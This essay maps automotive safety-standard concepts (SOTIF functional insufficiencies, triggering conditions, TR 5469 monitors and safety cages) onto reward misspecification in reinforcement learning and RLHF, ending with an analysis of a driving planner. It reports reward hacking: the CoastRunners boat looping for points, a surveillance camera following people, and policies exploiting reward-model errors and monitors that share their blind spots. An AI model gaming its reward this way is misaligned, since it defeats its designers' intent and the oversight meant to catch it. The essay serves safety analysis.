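# Reward Misspecification as a Functional Insufficiency: What Automotive Safety Engineering Offers for RL and RLHF

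## Hazards without a fault, and rewards that miss their purpose

Reward misspecification is a difference between what a machine-learning system's reward scores highly and what its designers wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In automotive engineering, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) concerns the danger a vehicle poses when every part works but the design is inadequate for some situation on the road. In both cases, a system does what its makers specified and the result is still wrong. Car makers have had an international standard for SOTIF since June 2022, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call ISO 21448.

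### Malfunctions and inadequate designs

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the vocabulary volume of that series, distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a chip that stops working, from systematic ones, such as a programming error present in every copy of the software. In one of the volume's examples, a system compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If the readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and switches to a safe state. The check works unless both sensors go wrong in the same way. Whether or not the check detects it, the fault is a departure from a correct reading.

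Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the function would be safe if it worked as specified, an assumption ISO (2022) states in the introduction to ISO 21448. The draft of Part 8 for the next edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. It still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system performs when nothing is wrong with it.

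ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault. It applies to functions that need an accurate picture of their surroundings and build it from complex sensors and algorithms, mainly emergency braking and all levels of driving automation, from simple assistance to driverless cars. Such a function may fail to perceive the environment correctly, cope badly with variations in sensor input, or make decisions that the people around it do not expect. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly where the function uses machine learning.

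ISO treats inadequate designs in a separate standard because the measures that deal with them differ from those that deal with departures from a good design, though it concedes that a bad design could be read as another systematic fault. It issued a preliminary specification in 2019 and a draft in 2021. The 2022 edition widened the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring cars in use. A revision of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026.

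### The vocabulary

ISO calls the flaw in such a design a functional insufficiency, and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, perhaps an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road activates it. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete specification of headway lets the car follow the vehicle ahead too closely. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to hazardous behaviour when activated, such as a sensor with too short a range or a processor that is too slow. The condition that activates either kind is called the triggering condition, and it can consist of several conditions that build up gradually.

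ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft on which national standards bodies voted, used "performance limitation" where the final 2022 edition uses "performance insufficiency". The draft also described an insufficiency of specification as "leading to" hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition changed this to "contributing to", which suits accidents with several causes. Its definitions also add designs that cannot prevent, or cannot detect and mitigate, certain kinds of foreseeable misuse by the driver.

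ISO uses the word "specification" broadly, to include requirements that engineers derive later from a hazard analysis or from assumptions about another component, even if their company would never call these its specification. It uses "intended" narrowly. The intended functionality is the specified functionality, so a car can perform its intended function exactly and be dangerous because of it. In writing about reinforcement learning, "intended" usually means what the designers had in mind, whether or not they managed to write it down. The two meanings differ whenever a specification is wrong, which can confuse people who move between the fields.

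The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which engineers design a system to operate. It includes roads, speeds and weather, as well as conditions of the system itself, such as the range of its sensors. An acceptance criterion is the level of risk below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO defines "unreasonable" by society's moral concepts in a given context, so the threshold is not purely technical. The criterion can be a number from traffic statistics, such as one accident in so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system might be acceptable if it disturbs the car's path no more than a gust of side wind.

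### From insufficiency to harm

ISO illustrates triggering conditions with an emergency braking system, and the same example can show the whole causal chain. Suppose a car's perception software is imperfect at distinguishing vehicles from other objects. This performance insufficiency may have no consequences for years. Then, on a highway, the car approaches a road sign in circumstances that make the software mistake the sign for a vehicle ahead. Those circumstances are the triggering condition. The perception component now reports a vehicle that does not exist, which ISO calls an "output insufficiency", and the car brakes hard on an open road, which is the hazardous behaviour.

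Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain that a hazardous event occurs when hazardous behaviour coincides with conditions in which it can lead to harm. In the braking example, another car must be following closely; on an empty road, the same manoeuvre is only unpleasant. Even with a car close behind, its driver may avoid harm by braking in time or changing lane. Harm here means only physical injury or damage to people's health, according to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for safety-analysis software that lists the older standard's vocabulary.

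A car can stop suddenly for different reasons. If a short circuit in the brake controller causes the stop, the case falls under ISO 26262. If a misread sign causes it, the car has a performance insufficiency. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) describes an insufficiency of specification. A person drives a car remotely over a data connection, and the designers have specified that the car brakes whenever the connection drops. When it drops, the car brakes as specified and the vehicle behind runs into it. The fallback rule was inadequate for a foreseeable situation, even though the brakes worked and the car performed within its abilities. In the paper's simulation, such a rear-end collision had a non-negligible probability.

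Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that the model lacks the concepts to describe errors over time. An object detector that misses an obstacle in a single camera frame usually does no damage, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but repeated misses during the approach can cause a crash. Their distinction between perception errors and planning errors also matters for rewards. Engineers can check a perception error against the truth, because the obstacle was either there or not. A planned action has no such truth to check against, so engineers can only assess its quality, or its distance from a policy they would have preferred, and they must first decide what quality means.

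Drivers can also contribute to harm by using a system in unintended ways. ISO calls this direct misuse when it helps trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when someone switches on a highway function in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a driver may fall asleep while supervising a highway assistant that steers and controls speed. The monitoring camera fails to detect this, and the car strays onto a wrong path. This case involves two insufficiencies, one in the perception that produced the wrong path and one in the camera that should have detected the inattention, and each needs its own triggering condition before harm can occur.

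Both kinds of misuse are in scope if they are reasonably foreseeable, but deliberate abuse is not. The 2021 draft gives the example of a driver who fixes a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. ISO excludes cyberattacks (covered by ISO/SAE 21434), faults (covered by ISO 26262), and hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. It also excludes airbags and stability control, because engineers already have well-trusted ways of testing them.

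### Four areas, and the steps between them

Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether anyone has identified them yet. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the resulting areas as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

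The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. The misread sign begins in Area 3, as an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a test driver reports it, it moves to Area 2, where engineers can work on it. If they improve the software until the car no longer brakes for such signs, the scenario moves to Area 1. "Unknown" means unknown to the developers, so a scenario can change areas without any change to the car.

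The standard divides the work into nine clauses, 5 to 13. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises each one. Work starts with a specification and a design (Clause 5), including the operational design domain and the driving policy, ISO's name for the rules that define acceptable vehicle actions.

Next, engineers identify hazards (Clause 6) by asking what the vehicle could do that might hurt someone, both inside and outside its operational design domain. They drop a behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it could cause is generally controllable or generally harmless. They keep unneeded emergency braking because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither generally controllable nor generally harmless.

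They set the acceptance criterion in the same clause. For unneeded braking, ISO's worked example requires that the braking system cause such events no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is calculated from traffic statistics by dividing the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. Betschinske and colleagues find this benchmark cautious because many unneeded stops end without a collision, but generous because real braking systems do not prevent every rear-end collision that they might be credited with. Setting an acceptance criterion can therefore involve a good deal of judgement, even when the criterion looks exact.

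After documenting the hazards, engineers search for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce them (Clause 7). If the risk looks too high, they modify the function (Clause 8). They can improve a component, restrict the function to easier conditions, arrange for the driver to take over, or make misuse harder. A modification changes the specification, so engineers then repeat the process from the beginning.

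If the risk looks tolerable, the developers write a test strategy (Clause 9). They then verify the sensors, planning algorithms, actuators and assembled system in known scenarios (Clause 10). They cannot list test cases for unknown scenarios, so the recommended methods are exploratory driving on real roads and long trials with fleets of vehicles (Clause 11). These trials must provide statistical evidence that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion, which becomes very expensive at high levels of automation. A review of all the evidence leads to a recommendation on release (Clause 12). After release, the manufacturer monitors the cars (Clause 13) and feeds new problems back into the process.

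The sequence sets out what engineers should look for and when, but gives much less detail on how to find it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that ISO suggests analysing a system's architecture for potential insufficiencies but provides no concrete method. Anyone who borrows the standard's distinctions and order of work still has to find the flaws by other means.

### Policies, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes the decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, defines the policy as the agent's strategy for choosing actions, expressed as a probability for each action in each state. In ISO 21448, by contrast, a driving policy is a set of rules about which actions are acceptable. A learned policy contains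 no such rules unless training happens to produce behaviour that conforms to them.

The reward function, *r*, is the rule that assigns the number. Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]$$

Here *s* and *a* are the state and action at each step, numbered from 0, and 𝔼 is the average over all the courses events might take under the policy. The sum inside the brackets is the return. For an agent already partway through a task, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the return as the sum of the rewards still to come, with the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinking each reward according to how far off it is. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the return.

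The discount factor γ can determine whether the best policy does what the designer intended. Suppose an agent can either take 50 points at once and stop, or collect 1 point at every step forever. The endless option has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that value is 10, so the best policy takes the 50 points. With γ = 0.99, it is 100, so the best policy never stops. If the designer meant the 50 points as the goal and the single points as encouragement along the way, the agent would behave as intended in the first case and loop forever in the second.

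The designer's purpose enters the formula only through *r*, so if *r* omits part of that purpose, a policy that ignores the omitted part can be optimal. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward by exploiting such a gap.

### Learning the reward from people

For many tasks, nobody can write down a satisfactory *r*. It is hard even to begin writing a rule that scores how polite a letter is or how helpful an answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as a technique that emerged mainly for such hard-to-specify problems. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT.

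The procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) has three stages and starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The first stage trains the model further on good answers that people have written. This teaches it to follow instructions, but good answers are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom have one correct example. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

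The second stage makes use of that. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better. In one record from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the annotator preferred it. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties the scores to the choices:

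$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, annotators should prefer each one half the time. A lead of 1 point means annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves every probability unchanged. The reward model therefore ranks answers, and a score alone does not show that an answer is good.

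In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The prompt plays the part of the state and the whole answer that of the action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so no later rewards remain to discount. Developers then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

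The second term is a penalty, weighted by τ, that grows as the new policy π moves away from a reference policy, typically the model from the first stage. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, so without a penalty the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better by human standards. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit errors in the reward, but it does not correct those errors.

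Those errors arise because human feedback is, according to Liu and colleagues, noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, and because the reward model must generalise from a limited sample of it. RLHF is also no longer the only training method that uses a reward to shape a language model. Lambert now counts it as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

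### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016) describes a well-known early case of a misspecified reward that involves no human feedback. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they used it as the reward.

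The trained agent did not finish the race. It circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each pass to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented the circling. They also warned that a learned reward could have its own flaws, including high scores for behaviour that matches no reasonable goal.

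ISO's causal chain fits the episode quite well. The insufficiency of specification is a score that omits progress towards the finish. The triggering condition is the lagoon, where three targets close together keep reappearing. The circling and the collisions stand in for hazardous behaviour, and the chain stops there because nobody can be injured in a video game. The lagoon moved from Area 3 to Area 2 when the researchers watched the agent play. The triggering condition fits less well than the other links, because a car comes upon a confusing road sign by chance, whereas training rewarded the boat for every return to the lagoon, so the agent spent its time there.

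## What safety standards say about reward hacking

Reward hacking appears by name in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) known as TR 5469. The report covers AI in safety-related equipment generally, including industrial machines and medical devices as well as cars, and it describes methods without imposing requirements. Its definition of harm is broader than the car makers' because it includes damage to property and the environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes an identical text in India under the same title (2024).

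### A camera that follows people

Clause 8.4.3.1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes reward hacking as a way for an AI to "game" its reward function. The AI finds a solution that is mathematically better but dangerous if it violates the assumptions and constraints of the real situation. The clause's example is a camera system that sweeps an area to detect people. It earns very high reward if it detects people constantly, so it follows them around and may miss critical events elsewhere.

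Suppose the camera can look at one of four areas at a time and earns a point for every second a person is in view. With one person present, sweeping the areas evenly earns about 15 points a minute, while following that person earns 60. Training therefore favours following the person, which leaves the other three areas unwatched. The designers assumed the camera would sweep all four areas, so they gave no reward for looking at an empty one, even though a fire could start there.

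ISO/IEC returns to reward hacking in a note on the word "validation". In machine learning, validation can mean checking that training has converged on a stable result, while safety engineers use the word for evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. The camera's training could converge perfectly on following people, but that would not show that the camera is fit for its purpose.

### Checking the reward with another system

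ISO/IEC suggests two countermeasures. One is an independent system that verifies the rewards that the main system reports, then learns and adapts to counter it. The other is a reward function that developers train beforehand, based solely on the desired outcome and with no direct relationship to the main system.

Verifying detections would not have stopped the camera from following people, because a person is there each time it earns a point. An accurate checker would catch a camera that earned points from a poster of a face, but to flag the camera for following people, it would need another standard, such as how long each area has gone unwatched. Somebody would have to think of that standard.

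A separately trained reward comes closer, because its designers start from the outcome. They could ask people to watch recordings of whole shifts and judge whether the camera missed anything important. An RLHF reward model is roughly this kind of reward, since developers usually fit it to human judgements before reinforcement learning begins. Training the reward separately prevents the policy from influencing how the reward is made, but the policy can still find outputs that the reward model overrates.

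ISO/IEC's independent checker is itself a learning system, so its value depends on whether it fails in the same circumstances as the system it checks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this matters when several safeguards are used together. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same circumstances. In the second case, nine of the safeguards add no protection.

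Reinforcement learning can make failures more common than this calculation suggests. The calculation treats failures as chance events, but training searches for whatever earns high reward. If the main system and its checker both overrate some behaviour, training can make a rare shared error frequent, much as it kept the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon.

Language models are particularly exposed to shared errors. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's judgements replace or supplement people's. Dung and Mai note that the method works even when developers build the judge and the model in training from the same starting model. Both are then likely to inherit its gaps.

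ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows a monitor that watches an AI system to use AI itself, but advises engineers to consider how independent the two are. Engineers can make networks fail differently by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and problem formulations. TR 5469 also warns that comparing two systems trained on the same data is unlikely to show whether the data covered every safety-relevant scenario. For reward hacking, the problem formulation matters most, because two cameras with different sensors and training footage will both follow people if both earn points for detections.

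A fixed rule has no learned blind spots. ISO/IEC describes a "safety cage", in which a conventional function keeps the AI's actions within limits. A rule that the camera must look at every area once every 30 seconds would have stopped it from continuously following its target, whatever the reward. If the limits are too tight, however, the AI merely imitates the limiter and adds little. Someone must also be able to state the limit, which is easy for a camera's movements but hard for the helpfulness of an answer.

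### Training data in place of a specification

Conventional safety engineering relies on written requirements. If a requirement says that a machine must stop within half a second after someone opens its guard, an engineer can find the code responsible and test it. Clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469 says that in machine learning, the choice of training data and the loss function (the number that training minimises) together replace the formal specification of behaviour. The information that a specification would contain is implicit in the data as a whole, so engineers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement.

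The clause does not mention rewards, but a reward is in effect a loss with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the training environment take the place of the specification. In RLHF, much of the specification is spread across annotators' choices. The annotator who preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa may have done so because it was correct or because it advised checking the latest sources. The choice alone does not show which, so a reward model could learn to reward either quality.

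The lack of separate statements also makes repairs harder. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design each risk reduction so that it does not interfere with the others, and test each one separately. In machine learning, data added to reduce one risk can weaken what the model learned about another.

### Is a wrong reward a fault?

If the reward serves as a specification, a wrong reward looks like what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification. There is also a good case for calling it a systematic fault. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one deterministically linked to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or a similar factor. A wrong reward fits this definition well, because every copy of the trained system has the problem and replacing the hardware does not help. ISO 21448 acknowledges that this reading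 is possible.

The argument against calling reward hacking a fault is that ISO 26262 deals with deviations from the intended functionality, and a policy that maximises its reward has not deviated from what its designers specified. Rewards can also contain ordinary faults. If a design document calls for a collision penalty and a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the code with the document. If the designers never thought of collisions, the reviewer will find no discrepancy. The label therefore affects whether engineers check the reward against its design documents or question the documents themselves.

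Specialists draw the boundary in different places. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) places incomplete requirements and technical limitations generally outside the scope of ISO 26262. Czarnecki and Kuwajima hold that both standards deal with functional insufficiencies of components, although ISO 26262 does not yet sufficiently cover those of AI components. Some cases seem to fall under both. For example, a car maker's specification may require a safe following distance, but the team that trains the planner leaves distance out of the reward. The reward is then an insufficient specification for a component and also departs from a sound specification for the vehicle.

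A learned reward could instead have a performance insufficiency. A reward model is a network with limited accuracy, like an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Suppose developers want the answers that annotators prefer, but the reward model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one that annotators would choose. The developers' specification was adequate, but the network did not meet it. Developers can measure such errors by comparing the model's scores with human choices held out from training.

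For the policy, however, the same error is an insufficiency of specification, because the reward model's scores define the training objective, so the label depends on which component the engineers are analysing. The reward model may also predict annotators accurately while the annotators prefer bad answers because they cannot spot the mistakes. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF assumes that people recognise good performance and that reward models represent their preferences faithfully. More comparisons may help if the reward model predicts people poorly, but if people cannot recognise good performance, the developers have chosen the wrong target and more comparisons of the same kind will only reproduce it.

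*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) identifies a problem with all these labels. ISO defines functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behaviour, but neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines hazardous behaviour. Trying to reconstruct a definition from the diagrams in ISO 21448 leads back to functional insufficiencies. Car engineers can partly manage without a definition because they broadly agree on what dangerous driving looks like. Chatbot developers agree less about which answers are hazardous, and they must decide this before they can call a reward insufficient.

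### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Training can also produce bad behaviour from a correct reward. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will encode the intended behaviour. Suppose the camera is rewarded for noticing incidents in any area, as its owners want, but every incident in training happens near the door. A policy that always watches the door gets the maximum reward in training, but later misses a fire that starts by the window. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

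Scoring the harmful behaviour with the reward function distinguishes the two problems. A high score means the reward is wrong, while a low score means the policy has learned something other than what the reward favours. The CoastRunners boat outscored human players while circling, so its reward was wrong. The camera by the door would receive no reward for the fire it missed. The test is less reliable with a learned reward, since the reward model may score unfamiliar behaviour incorrectly.

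The camera by the door has a performance insufficiency if only the reward counts as the specification. If the training data also count, as in clause 9.2.1, the camera has an insufficiency of specification, because the data left out incidents in most of the building.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a similar gap in driving, where a car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden from view. The paper traces this functional insufficiency to a specification that omits occluded areas. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. If the car relies on machine learning, one possible remedy is to add occlusion scenarios to the training data. Similarly, the camera needs training data that includes incidents in other areas, and rewriting its reward would not help.

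### AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives car makers their own guidance on AI. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements such as trained models. It therefore covers both inadequate outputs and faults, but as separate causes.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the guidance to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins considers only errors from functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware failures and systematic faults in the computer platform to other analyses. He derives requirements for the network from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The network must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres on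 the car's planned path, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements are separate from the loss function, so a network could do well in training and still visibly fail them. Keeping requirements separate from the reward would help in the same way. If the camera had to meet a requirement that no area go unwatched for more than 30 seconds, the first test would expose its following behaviour. Such requirements are harder to write for a driving policy, because engineers have no ground truth to check a planned manoeuvre against.

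ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but no dedicated section on rewards or reinforcement learning. Its guidance concerns machine learning in general, so an engineer could still treat a wrong reward as a cause of output insufficiencies.

### Revisions in progress

The working draft of ISO 21448 that ISO began in July 2026 has the same stated scope as the 2022 edition, and that scope does not mention rewards.

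On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two parts of a planned 8800 series as projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts can refine these requirements for particular methods, so one could cover reinforcement learning.

TR 5469 is also leading to a document with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, says that existing general standards for functional safety do not comprehensively address AI. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance, on 6 May 2024. Part 3, on examples of application, has reached the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Engineers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards,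 according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body, DIN.

### Has anyone applied ISO 21448 to RLHF?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of ISO 21448 to an RLHF reward. Some recent work connects the standard with AI agents, but as tools for the analysis, not as the systems being analyzed. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses agents to generate test scenarios for autonomous systems. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if running it in simulation exposes a functional gap that violates a safety constraint.

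*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) evaluates language models that control cars. It treats refusals, very long delays and sideways manoeuvres in response to speed instructions as failures relevant to hazards. Its sample of 30 is enough to show that dangerous cases exist, but too small to generalise from. Refusals are the most relevant to RLHF, because developers may reward a chatbot for declining risky requests, and a refusal while driving can itself be dangerous. Analysis that traces such refusals back to the reward model is missing.

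The closest published work, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), applies ISO 21448 to a conventional driving planner. The planner chooses a car's path by minimising a cost function, which serves much the same purpose as a reward.

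## A driving planner that minimises a cost function

Mirko Conrad and Georg Schildbach published *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* in 2024, and a journal version followed in August 2025. They analyse a trajectory planner, the software that decides where a car should be over the next few seconds. The planner uses model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly calculating the best course of action for a short period ahead and carrying out only the beginning of it. Engineers write the cost function by hand, and the car's computer minimises it while the car drives, without any training.

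### How the planner chooses a path

Every 50 milliseconds the planner receives a map, the state of the car, and the positions and predicted movements of other vehicles. A mathematical model of the car predicts, in 120 steps, where a given sequence of steering and acceleration would take it over the next six seconds. An optimisation program, the solver, searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. The car follows the start of that sequence until the next calculation replaces it.

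A simple version of the cost is

$$J=-w_s\,s_N+\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[w_e\,e_t^2+w_o\,o_t+w_u\,u_t^2\right]$$

Here *s* is the distance covered by the last step *N*, *e* is the sideways distance from the lane centre, *o* is a number that rises as the car nears an obstacle, and *u* is the steering, braking and acceleration effort. The weights *w* set how much each term counts.

Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry. In six seconds it would travel 130 metres if it stayed there and 170 if it overtook, but overtaking would add 25 points to the cost for steering and acceleration. If each metre subtracts one point and the other terms are equal, staying has a cost of −130 and overtaking has a cost of −145, so the car overtakes. If an engineer doubles the weight on steering and acceleration, the cost of overtaking rises to −120 and the car stays behind the lorry.

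The planner must also respect constraints. Unlike a cost term, which other terms can outweigh, a constraint may not be broken to lower the total cost. In Conrad and Schildbach's planner, the safety constraints forbid collisions and keep the tyres from slipping. Other constraints cover traffic rules and comfort, and the planner may relax these in an emergency.

Some designers put such limits into the cost itself. The planner in *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) assigns an infinite cost to any path with a predicted collision. *Mosaic* (2026), a system that chooses between paths from rule-based and learned planners, multiplies a path's performance score by its safety scores, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Both methods work like constraints, whereas enough progress could outweigh a large but finite penalty.

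### From two hazards to fourteen insufficiencies

Conrad and Schildbach treat the planner as a component that a supplier might sell to several car makers, so they have to make assumptions about the rest of the car. They assume accurate maps and reliable predictions of other vehicles' movements, so their analysis excludes perception errors. The planner's operational design domain is the German Autobahn, at temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and speeds up to 130 km/h.

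Conrad and Schildbach consider two hazards, the vehicle leaving its assigned lane and the vehicle colliding with something. Engineers would normally break these down into requirements for each component. Because they have no particular vehicle in mind, Conrad and Schildbach instead assume five requirements for the planner. It must deliver a path within 30 milliseconds, and the data describing the path must be consistent. The path must stay within the limits of the engine, brakes and steering, and it must avoid collisions. A more detailed model of the car must also be able to follow the path without the tyres slipping.

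The analysis uses methods listed in ISO 21448 to find causes. It covers the operational design domain, the connections between components, the solver's possible outputs, and unusual German road signs. It also takes triggering conditions from an earlier study of lane keeping that used STPA, a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe control actions. It lists 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions, some with several variants.

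One entry concerns the six-second planning horizon. If the stationary end of a traffic jam lies just beyond it, a fast car may be unable to stop once the jam comes within range. Conrad and Schildbach therefore limit the car to speeds from which it can stop within six seconds of full braking. At their maximum deceleration of 10 m/s², the limit is 216 km/h, which is no restriction. On the slipperiest road in the original domain, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², and the limit falls to about 32 km/h. They also propose to exclude very slippery roads and temperatures below 4 °C from the domain.

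Conrad and Schildbach's descriptions and remedies indicate which part of the planner is at fault for most of the insufficiencies, although they do not sort the insufficiencies by part.

| Insufficiency | Where it lies | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cannot help form a lane for ambulances in a jam | Constraints, and the cost of leaving the lane centre | Special driving mode |
| 2. Odd or dangerous manoeuvres in unusual traffic | No single part | Special driving modes |
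| 3. Cannot dodge an obstacle by driving between lanes or on the shoulder | Constraints | Mode with looser lane rules |
| 4. Horizon too short for stopping | Planning horizon | Speed limit |
| 5. Too cautious when right of way is unclear or a faster car cuts in | Model of other drivers (right of way); cost weights (cut-ins) | Further research; retuning |
| 6. No collision-free path satisfies the constraints | Constraints | Backup planner, looser distance rule |
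| 7. Path that the car cannot physically follow | Vehicle model | Better tyre model on slippery roads |
| 8. Planner and steering controller cause oscillations | Connection between components | Keep the first 200 ms of the previous path |
| 9. Ignores a car close behind | Cost terms and constraints | Penalty on hard braking |
| 10. Calculation takes too long | Solver | Allow up to 180 ms |
| 11. Poor model of a top-heavy or unevenly loaded car | Vehicle model | Further simulation |
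| 12. Braking grows stronger along a line of cars | Cost weights | Retuning |
| 13. Drives into a situation with no safe path left | Horizon and constraints | Backup planner, collision mitigation |
| 14. Solver fails for numerical reasons | Solver | Backup planner |

The cost function explains the growing wave of braking and contributes to three other entries. Only these four resemble a wrong reward, and the closest match is the car that ignores the vehicle behind it. The engineers left that vehicle out of the collision constraints because the law makes the following driver responsible for keeping a distance. The planner could then brake hard whenever this lowered its cost, and cause a rear-end collision while meeting its specification.

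Conrad and Schildbach's remedy is to penalise hard braking strongly and add a cost for being too close to the vehicle behind. The braking penalty is fairly safe to add because a separate constraint still forbids hitting anything in front. If collisions were only another cost term, a strong enough braking penalty could give a crash a lower total cost than an emergency stop. The usual RLHF objective has no such constraints, so correcting one part of the reward can more easily weaken another.

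### A backup that cannot detect a wrong cost

The largest modification is a second planner that runs on a separate computer with a different solver. It ignores comfort and traffic rules and uses a more accurate tyre model. A monitoring module decides when the second planner should take over, mainly from the code the first planner's solver returns. Code 1 means the solver has found an optimal path, code 2 means it has found a usable path that may not be the best, code 3 means no permissible path exists, and code 4 means the solver has not found one. The second planner takes over in some cases when the first has no usable path.

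With a badly chosen cost function, the solver still finds the lowest-cost path and returns code 1 rather than 3 or 4, so the backup stays inactive. The backup also follows largely the same specification, so it probably shares any omission. The redesign therefore protects well against unsolvable problems but offers little protection when the problem is misspecified.

Several other remedies depend on components outside the planner. For example, another module must detect a traffic jam before the planner can switch to the mode for letting ambulances through.

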